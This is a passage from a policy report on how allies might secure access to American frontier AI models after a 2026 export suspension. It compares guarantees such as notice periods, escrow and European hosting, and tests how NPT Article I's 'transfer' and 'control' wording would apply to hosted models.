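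Canada published its AI strategy on 4 June, with more than C$2.3 billion in new spending. CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026) reported that C$700 million of this would subsidise computing for companies that build and run AI models. Canada had formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany in February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In April the Canadian developer Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha announced a partnership. Fortune (2026) described it as part of a wider effort by such "middle powers" to offer alternatives to American and Chinese technology.

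Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which dates from April, and its £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware both came before the order. So did Lumen Sovereign, a model that the British start-up Cosine intends to train entirely on British infrastructure. Its backers include BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, according to City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*.

### Decisions after the order

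France acted fastest. On 16 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million for AI and a common chatbot for all state services (Asharq Al-Awsat, *France to Invest €655 Mln in AI*). He said France must not depend on "the goodwill of certain partners" who could cut off access (Modern Ghana, *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*, 2026).

The order explains Lecornu's words better than it explains the spending. A government is unlikely to put together €655 million in four days, and he spoke on the eve of VivaTech, a large technology fair where ministers like to make announcements. The chatbot also looks like the next step in an older project. In 2025 the French state's digital directorate, DINUM, agreed with the French developer Mistral to test its models until June 2026 (DINUM, 2025). From December, the state tested an AI assistant with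 10,000 licences, according to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026).

Lecornu also announced that France's domestic intelligence agency would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, and linked the change directly to the order. But Germany's domestic intelligence service had made the same switch some weeks earlier, according to Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France’s ChapsVision*, so the move away from Palantir did not begin with Anthropic. On 19 June France declared military AI an essential security interest, as the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) announced.

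The EU's largest later decision was a tender for AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The tender opened on 30 July and covers up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public money. The Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by the American think tank Brookings, notes that the programme dates from February 2025 and that the public commitment has since shrunk. The first sites should open around the middle of 2028.

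The British government used the order to defend its existing policy. On 16 June Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the House of Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised only to take the idea back to the department. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records her saying Britain would rather supply parts of the AI industry that other countries cannot do without. By late July the Sovereign AI fund had invested in three start-ups, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026).

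Canada and the EU launched an "Alliance for the Future" in Montréal on 30 October, with sovereignty among its stated aims, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported that eight companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, promised in December to work together on AI. But no government has yet committed to a joint model that could replace Mythos.

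European governments also moved closer to Washington. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI, though France had at first opposed joining. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* observed that the EU joined while the White House was restricting EU members' access to the best models.

### Why an ally might still depend on American models

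Cost is the simplest reason for allies not to build their own models. Brookings reports that five American companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. That is more than twenty times the full €30 billion for the EU's AI gigafactories. Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. Money does not guarantee a leading model either. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) noted that Meta was to spend $125 billion that year, more than Germany's defence budget, and that its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

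The damage from the order was also limited. A week into the suspension, Shamir correctly predicted that access would return, partly because the order barred foreign staff whom Anthropic needed to develop its next models. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the leading open models remained available. Shamir argued that most European work, apart from some cyber defence, needed nothing stronger.

That exception matters because cyber defence was the purpose of Glasswing. The order also came before European ministries had built much of their work around American models. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen quoted by The Decoder, warns against the nuclear comparison because withdrawing a bomb weakens a country's defence, whereas withdrawing a model that companies use every day could also damage its economy. If he is right, dependence will become riskier as European companies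 and ministries use the models more, even if the supplier's behaviour does not change.

Some researchers conclude that Europe should bargain for access instead of competing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the same outlet that Europe cannot develop rivals to Mythos or Fable. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible trade threats.

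### The case for building together

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think a country like Sweden has two bad choices if it acts alone. It can adopt foreign models, which their suppliers may restrict, or hold back and risk falling behind. Their third option is a partnership of mid-sized economies that would pool chips, energy, researchers and data to train their own models. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity, for example, while others brought more computing power.

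Until recently, training a leading model required a huge number of chips in one place, more than any single European site could power. Distributed training lets data centres in different countries work on the same model, so the partners would not need to agree on one giant site. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that distributed training does not give Europe more chips and that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models.

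They also argue for a partnership on safety grounds. A state that only has access to a finished model has no say in how the developer trains it, while members of a partnership could decide which behaviour to reward and how fast to proceed. This is an advantage over nuclear sharing, in which an ally in the Nuclear Planning Group can discuss the use of a bomb but has no part in designing it. But a partnership racing to catch up might face the same pressure to cut corners as the companies do.

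Supporters often cite Airbus, the European aircraft maker that several governments helped to create. The Brookings paper contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards but produced no competitor to the American providers. Airbus had capital, binding orders and one company responsible for delivering aircraft, while Gaia-X had little money and nobody in charge of a product. The paper therefore calls for governments to commit part of their purchasing in advance. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, far more than any plausible AI subsidy.

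Brookings also suggests concentrating on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids rather than competing over general chatbots. It would start with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry. This goal is more achievable, but these models would not replace Mythos for finding flaws in software.

Noetra also plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so Washington could still interfere. But losing the supply of chips would cause harm more slowly than losing access to hosted models, which happened to Anthropic's customers within hours in June. An export ban would stop new purchases, while chips already delivered would keep working and the finished weights would stay where they are.

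The United States asked West Germany to renounce the bomb, but it has not asked its allies to renounce their own AI models. President Trump has even criticised Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. The nearest thing to such a demand is a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. According to Brookings, the draft said that countries in Pax Silica could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a European and Asian partnership. If Washington sent the letter and applied it that way, allies would give up independence without any promise of access, a worse bargain than West Germany got.

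### What would make a promise of access credible

A promise of access is worth more if the supplier would lose something by breaking it, or if the user could carry on without the supplier. A contract with Anthropic meets neither condition if the US government orders the company to cut off access, because the company has to obey. The promise would therefore have to come from the US government. The comparison of four methods below is this report's own, and it extends the nuclear precedent and ordinary commercial practice to AI models.

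The United States could promise, say, ninety days' warning before it cut off an ally, much as Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. Hospitals and banks would then have time to move to another model. However, the supplier could not react quickly to a dangerous flaw, and attackers could exploit the flaw during the notice period. An exception for emergencies would solve that problem, but the government that wanted to cut off access would also decide what counted as an emergency. A narrower rule could allow immediate suspension for two weeks and require the supplier to show its allies the evidence if it wanted longer. That rule would not have helped much in June, when the controls lasted eighteen days, because it would have allowed the first fourteen.

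The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they cause a crisis. Washington would give up little control to a group that only gave advice. Such a group might still have helped in June, if Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, is right that American officials were dealing with a domestic security worry and hardly considered the effect on allies. It would not help against a government that wanted that effect. To stop a deliberate suspension, the allies would need a veto, and if they used it, the United States would have to leave a model it believed to be dangerous running abroad. NATO's consensus rule is easier for Washington to accept, because an ally can use it only to block a nuclear mission, not to keep American bombs in Europe.

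In commercial escrow, a neutral party holds something valuable and releases it when agreed conditions are met. For a model, the supplier would deposit encrypted weights with a body in, say, Switzerland, which would give the ally the key if the supplier suspended access for more than a month without showing that the ally had misused the model. As in the American plan for NATO's bombs, the ally would receive nothing until a defined event, but the event would be a dispute with the supplier rather than a war fought alongside it.

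Escrow gives the user the strongest protection but carries the most risk for the supplier. Once the key was released, the supplier could not recall the model, just as it cannot recall open weights. Before then, Washington could undermine the arrangement by forbidding new deposits, and the copy in escrow would soon be out of date. The user would also need enough chips and engineers to run the model. It is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to this for a model that can write attacks, though it might for an older or weaker one.

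Shamir suggests that Europe build data centres for American companies, which badly need them. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to rent computing power. If an important share of Anthropic's capacity were in Europe, an order that provoked European governments could cost the company a lot of money, so it would lobby against the order.

A commenter on Shamir's essay points out the plan's weakness, which is that American orders bind the company wherever its servers are. Hosting therefore gives Europe influence before a decision but little protection after it. The supplier gives up little control as long as it holds the encryption keys and can delete the weights. If a European operator held the keys and could keep the model running, Europe would have real protection, but the supplier would give up nearly as much control as under escrow.

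The first two methods would burden Washington little enough that it might accept them, and they would help most if it might otherwise cut off access hastily or carelessly. If the cut-off were deliberate, an ally would do better with its own fallback, either a jointly built model or an open one it had already downloaded. Newer open models are not guaranteed. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, also quoted by The Decoder, warns that companies may stop releasing them.

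William Foster, the American arms control chief, argued in 1965 that Washington would lose leverage over an ally that acquired nuclear weapons. The United States would not necessarily lose influence over an ally that built a second-best AI model as a fallback, because the ally would still want the best model for its hardest work. It would, however, lose less if the supplier withdrew the best model.

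## Applying an NPT-style transfer ban to hosted AI models

No treaty bans the transfer of AI models, but researchers have drafted agreements that borrow from the NPT. Two of these drafts would control chips, but neither has a clear rule on the remote use of a model.

### What the drafts cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. The draft quotes Article I of the NPT as the precedent for its first article, but it forbids members to create superintelligence at all, whereas the NPT keeps existing weapons from spreading.

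Under the draft, members would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into sites open to inspection. They could sell AI chips to one another but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. The draft bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any run above 10²² needs the approval of American and Chinese inspectors. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft focuses on hardware because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

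The draft is less clear about outsiders who use members' chips over a network. In their notes on Article VI, Scher and colleagues write that the limits on sales would not by themselves stop outsiders from renting chips remotely. They add that members could also bar outsiders from renting chips or using AI models through programming interfaces, which implies that the draft permits both. But under Article I, only members may "own or operate" chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A lawyer could argue that a company operates a thousand rented chips if it chooses what they compute. Article II defines twenty terms, but not "operate", "access" or "transfer".

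MIRI's essay on countries outside the coalition relies on supervision to close this gap. Members would check how their chips are used, so they should notice an outsider doing banned work on them. The essay also proposes access to the coalition's computing clusters as a reward for joining, which would be a weak incentive if outsiders could rent the same chips.

Article VIII comes closest to a rule on remote use. It forbids members to assist banned research, including by hosting it or providing controlled chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country remotely operates chips in a third, and say all three states are responsible. The article covers only assistance with banned research, so a foreign ministry could keep using an existing model for its ordinary work. But the draft gives the ministry no right to that model. When the coalition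 tests a model, other members get access to it only if its owner agrees.

Haydn Belfield's "NPT for AI", one of four institutions proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also applies to chips. Its members would stop exporting large numbers of the best chips to any state that did not meet international safety standards for AI. This is closer to Article III of the NPT, which makes exports of nuclear material conditional on inspections, than to the transfer ban in Article I. Belfield writes that withholding chips would also withhold the most powerful AI systems, but a state without chips can still use a model hosted in another state.

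Belfield would provide access to models through the US-led partnership, and compares sending weights to licensed bodies in member states with sending low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations. Inspectors would check that the licensed bodies did not copy the model or retrain it in ways that made it dangerous. States may lawfully receive reactor fuel under inspection, so the analogy does not address what counts as a transfer of a weapon.

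### Article I with models in place of bombs

The clause below replaces "nuclear weapons" in Article I of the NPT with "frontier AI models", meaning the most capable models of the day, to test how the treaty's wording applies to them. The clause and the verdicts on it are this report's own.

> Each supplier state undertakes not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever frontier AI models, or control over such models, directly or indirectly; and not in any way to assist, encourage or induce any other state to make or otherwise acquire such models, or control over them.

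Here "model" means the weights and not the answers they produce, and the supplier state is responsible for what its companies do. A Belgian ministry and an American supplier could make any of these arrangements:

- **Ordinary remote access.** The ministry uses a model on American servers, on the same terms as other customers.
- **A dedicated government service.** The supplier reserves a copy for the ministry on separate American servers. It removes most filters and stops reviewing the ministry's records.
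- **Weights in Belgium.** The supplier runs a copy in a Belgian data centre and holds the encryption keys.
- **Retraining.** The ministry trains the model further on its own data, and the supplier keeps the new weights on its servers.
- **A wartime plan.** The ministry has no access in peacetime, but the supplier will hand it the weights if the allies go to war.

In the table, the narrow meaning of "transfer" is handing over possession, and the wide meaning is moving the model to another place or person. The narrow meaning of "control" is sole power to use the model, and the wide meaning is any directing or restraining influence over it.

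| Arrangement | "Transfer", narrow | "Transfer", wide | "Control", narrow | "Control", wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remote access | Lawful: the supplier keeps the weights | Lawful: the weights do not move | Lawful: the supplier can refuse a task or close the account | Breach: the ministry directs each task |
| Dedicated government service | Lawful: the supplier keeps the reserved copy | Probably lawful: the copy stays in America, though it serves one recipient | Probably lawful: the supplier can still switch the service off | Breach: the ministry directs each task, with few limits |
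| Weights in Belgium | Lawful: the supplier runs the machines and holds the keys | Breach: a copy has gone to another country | Lawful: the supplier can delete the copy | Breach: the ministry directs each task, and Belgium can cut the power |
| Retraining | Lawful: the ministry never receives the new weights | Lawful: the new weights stay on the supplier's servers | Lawful: the supplier decides whether the new version runs | Breach: the ministry also shapes how the model behaves |
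| Wartime plan, before a war | Lawful: the ministry has received nothing | Lawful: the weights have not moved | Lawful: the ministry cannot use the model | Probably lawful: a promise gives no influence over the model yet |
| Wartime plan, after the handover | Breach: the ministry has its own copy | Breach: the copy has gone to the ministry | Breach: nobody else can stop the ministry from using its copy | Breach: the ministry directs its copy freely |

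Every peacetime arrangement is lawful if "transfer" and "control" are both read narrowly. Reading "control" widely makes every arrangement that lets the ministry use the model a breach, while reading "transfer" widely changes the result only for the copy in Belgium. A state negotiating such a clause should therefore worry more about the definition of "control" than about that of "transfer".

Neither meaning of "control" works well at its extreme. The wide one would make it illegal to let a foreign school use a chatbot for math lessons, while the narrow one would allow almost any use of a model that the supplier could still switch off.

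The narrow meaning is hard to apply to the dedicated government service if the contract also forbids the supplier to refuse a task or suspend the service. The supplier could still shut the model down, but only by breaking the contract. It has kept the physical ability to stop the model but given up most of its right to do so, and whether it still has control depends on which of the two "control" means. This ambiguity hardly matters for a bomb in a Belgian vault, because the United States has both the codes and the right to withhold them.

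Read literally, the phrase "any recipient whatsoever" would also ban transfers within a country. AI companies routinely place weights with cloud providers, so this reading would stop Anthropic from running its models on Amazon's servers. Gromyko complained that the phrase barred a state from transfers to itself. That was a debating point for nuclear weapons, but it would be a practical problem for AI, where one company often makes a model and another runs it.

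### Help with building a model

The second half of the clause, on assistance, could be stricter than the first. Retraining is the clearest example. If the retrained version counts as a new frontier model, the supplier has helped Belgium make one, even though the weights never left America. Scher and colleagues count such work as training. Under their draft, retraining a model that existed before the agreement is illegal above 10²³ operations, and a run below 10²² needs no permission. Sixteen H100 chips would reach the lower limit in about a week.

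That rule leaves open which government has to report a larger run. The duty covers runs by a member state or by anyone in its jurisdiction. If a Belgian ministry orders a run and an American company carries it out in Virginia, both governments could have to report it, or each could claim that the duty falls on the other.

A ban on assistance "in any way" would cover much more than retraining. A good general-purpose model can explain how to train another model, write the code and help find errors. Ordinary remote access would therefore help the user state make its own model, however the treaty defined "transfer" and "control". Distillation would help more directly. States can accept the NPT's clause on assistance because storing a bomb in Belgium does not teach Belgians how to build one. A treaty on models would have to limit the clause to particular kinds of help, such as sharing training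 methods, or it would ban the whole trade in hosted models.

The wartime plan might also count as assistance, since it prepares Belgium to acquire a model. Critics make the same argument about training allied pilots. Belgian engineers could rehearse with an older open model, as those pilots do with dummy bombs, and the supplier would say it had transferred nothing.

After a war, however, the plan would be worse than its nuclear counterpart, because the United States could count the bombs that a Belgian squadron returned but could not be sure that Belgium had deleted every copy of a model.

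### Where the nuclear precedent helps, and where it fails

The precedent is most useful to a supplier that keeps weights in an ally's territory. The American argument for storing bombs abroad also applies to encrypted weights in a Belgian data centre, while a supplier whose weights never leave America does not need that argument. A supplier with weights in Belgium can also argue that Belgium's power to close the data centre does not give it control of the weights, just as an ally's power to close its airspace does not give it control of the bombs.

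One advantage the supplier has over the United States is that it can stop a hosted model in the middle of a task. In a war, the United States could not stop an allied pilot who ignored an order to return.

NATO nuclear sharing fails as a precedent for hosted models because a ministry with remote access already uses the model in peacetime. The supplier therefore cannot argue, as the United States does, that its ally has nothing it can use yet. It has to argue instead that use without possession doesn't count as a transfer. NATO's practice does not support this argument, because an allied pilot would gain possession and use of a weapon at the same moment. Even if every state agreed that a transfer took place at that moment, their agreement would not show whether possession or use made it a transfer.

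Suppose the United States kept a missile in New Mexico and gave a Belgian officer a terminal that could launch it at any target an American filter did not block. The United States would still hold the missile and could disconnect the terminal at any time. Few governments would accept that Belgium had received no control over the missile. Article I's separate ban on transferring control should cover such a case. If "control" meant only sole power, the terminal would be lawful, which is a good reason to think that definition is too narrow.

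A supplier can fairly reply that the missile has one terrible use, while most requests to a model are harmless. This suggests that a better test is whether the user state can direct the uses that the treaty is meant to prevent. If reliable filters block attacks on power grids, a ministry that drafts letters with the model has no control in the relevant sense. If the supplier has lifted those filters, as it may for a team that tests critical systems, the ministry is much closer to the officer at the terminal. On this test, the dedicated government service is more worrying than the copy in Belgium, although the copy looks more like nuclear sharing.

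### The objection that AI is too unlike the bomb

Some critics would say the NPT is the wrong model for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly non-weapons uses. It has no ingredient like enriched uranium that a few states can withhold. And its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. The essay proposes relying instead on standards and bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which help countries use a widely available technology safely.

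The first reason is a strong objection to the adapted clause. The NPT can ban bombs and still provide for civilian nuclear energy because a reactor is not a bomb. The same model weights, however, can be used to repair software or to attack it, so a ban on transferring them blocks both uses.

AI's value increases gradually, which creates a different difficulty because the models that count as "frontier" keep changing. The NPT divided states by a fixed date in 1967. A treaty that named the frontier models of 2026 would soon restrict ordinary software. Updating the definition every year would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which models qualified.

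A ban on sharing models has also become harder to enforce since the essay appeared. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. According to Francis (2026), it performed about as well as Claude Fable on benchmarks, and it came out a week after Fable returned from its suspension. A ministry that lost access to Fable could run Kimi K3 instead. If the United States promised not to share models, American companies would therefore lose their customers, and anyone could still get the same ability elsewhere. The argument is weaker for hacking, because British government tests found that open models were still some months behind. But a lead of a few months is a weak basis for a permanent treaty.

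The drafts by MIRI and Belfield reasonably treat advanced chips as the missing ingredient, AI's equivalent of uranium. Belfield points out that many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. AI Frontiers answers that smugglers have already taken large numbers of chips to China, and that Chinese firms can in time learn to make their own. The dispute is largely about how long chipmaking will stay this concentrated. A treaty on chips could achieve a lot if the concentration lasts twenty years, but if it lasts only five, it might end just as negotiators finish the treaty.

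Defenders of the nuclear comparison can also point to the NPT's bargain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses earlier work by Klein and Patrick on this bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons forgo them and receive peaceful nuclear technology under inspection. Such conditional access suits hosted models better than Article I's transfer ban, because a supplier can grant access, monitor its use and withdraw it. The same paper warns that inspections are hard to enforce when governments are in conflict, that AI develops faster than diplomacy, and that the industry might capture its regulator.

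Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that decisions about how to release advanced models can directly affect the dangers from weapons of mass destruction. Their argument supports controlling certain abilities, but it does not justify a ban on sharing every leading model.

The critics are therefore right that a general ban on transferring models would be too broad and would probably let some transfers through. But they have not shown that the NPT's wording offers no useful lessons. A narrower treaty on models that can write attacks or help design weapons would still have to settle whether a remote user has received anything. So would an aviation-style standard that let only some countries use a model, and so would an export rule, as the order of June 2026 showed.

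### Drafting choices and their costs

Four choices would spare an AI treaty much of the NPT's long argument over "transfer" and "control", but each would make the treaty harder to conclude or more burdensome once in force.

A treaty could define control by listing powers. The main powers over a hosted model are choosing tasks, setting filters, changing the weights, copying them and ending access. The parties might let a user state choose tasks but require the supplier to keep the other four powers. Ordinary access would then be lawful, and so would a copy in Belgium if the supplier held the keys. The dedicated service would breach the treaty once the supplier gave up its filters. Retraining would need a separate limit, perhaps a cap on the number of operations. Scher and colleagues note that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 1974 treaty that limited American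 and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

Numerical limits have the drawback of measuring what is easy to count. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing power instead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds a similar tension in the conditions for relaxing an AI treaty, because those that are easiest to verify tend to track the real danger less accurately. If a treaty lists powers instead, states will treat any power missing from the list as permitted. The list also makes explicit which state is subordinate to the other. The United States refused to name alliances in the NPT partly to spare West Germany that kind of embarrassment, and a user state today might be similarly embarrassed by a clause saying it may never change the model it depends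 on.

The treaty would need a separate rule for war. The simplest would keep the treaty in force and let suppliers give allies more remote access, but not the weights. The supplier could end the extra access after a ceasefire, whereas nobody could recall copies of the weights. The disadvantage is that an ally would lose the model if an enemy cut the cables to America. If the parties wanted an exception that allowed a handover of the weights, they would have to state who could invoke it, for what kind of war, and when it ended. Allies might find this so divisive that they would rather leave the question open, as NATO did. The MIRI draft contains no rule for wartime, although its Article XII lets members attack projects that are trying to build superintelligence.

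Notice periods for leaving the treaty involve a similar compromise. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months, compared with three in the NPT. Finke proposes four months, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a large data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. A longer period gives the other members more time to prepare, but a government that feels trapped is more likely to break the treaty than to wait.

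The rule on emergencies should also cover the supplier. After the June suspension, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, Axios reported. Negotiators could adapt a mechanism from the MIRI draft, which lets the head of its technical body change certain limits at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it. A suspension of access could lapse in the same way. If the other members were not convinced, the supplier state would then have to restore access to a model it still believed to be unsafe.

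Before anyone signs, each government could also publish what it thinks "transfer" and "control" mean, and the others would have, say, six months to object. The treaty could make any interpretation that drew no objections binding on everyone. Such a rule would have brought the American claim about war into the open in 1967, while states could still have refused to sign. It might also have prevented the NPT, which depended on letting each side keep its own interpretation. A small state whose foreign ministry has only two specialists in AI could also miss a deadline and be bound by an interpretation it had never studied.

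An explanation outside a treaty carries less weight than one in its text. Scher and colleagues print explanatory notes beside each of their articles, but the statement that outsiders may still rent chips appears only in the notes. A member that disliked it could cite the words "own or operate" in Article I and ignore the notes. Moving the rule into the article would fix this, but negotiators would then argue about whether outsiders should have remote access at all.

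The last choice is to give somebody the power to settle disputes. The NPT has no article on this, so its parties have argued over nuclear sharing at one review conference after another. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a member accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the Executive Council can order closer monitoring, make the member give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the council begins with only two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so the United States could block action on a Belgian complaint about an American supplier.

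The parties could stop a state from voting in its own case, or they could send disputes to an independent panel of lawyers and engineers. Finke explains that governments might resist a panel because they may weigh the risks of AI differently from the experts, and a state that expects the experts to overrule it is less likely to join. The United States and China would give up the most, since complaints about hosted models would usually concern their companies. If either country stayed out of the ban, users could turn to that country's models.
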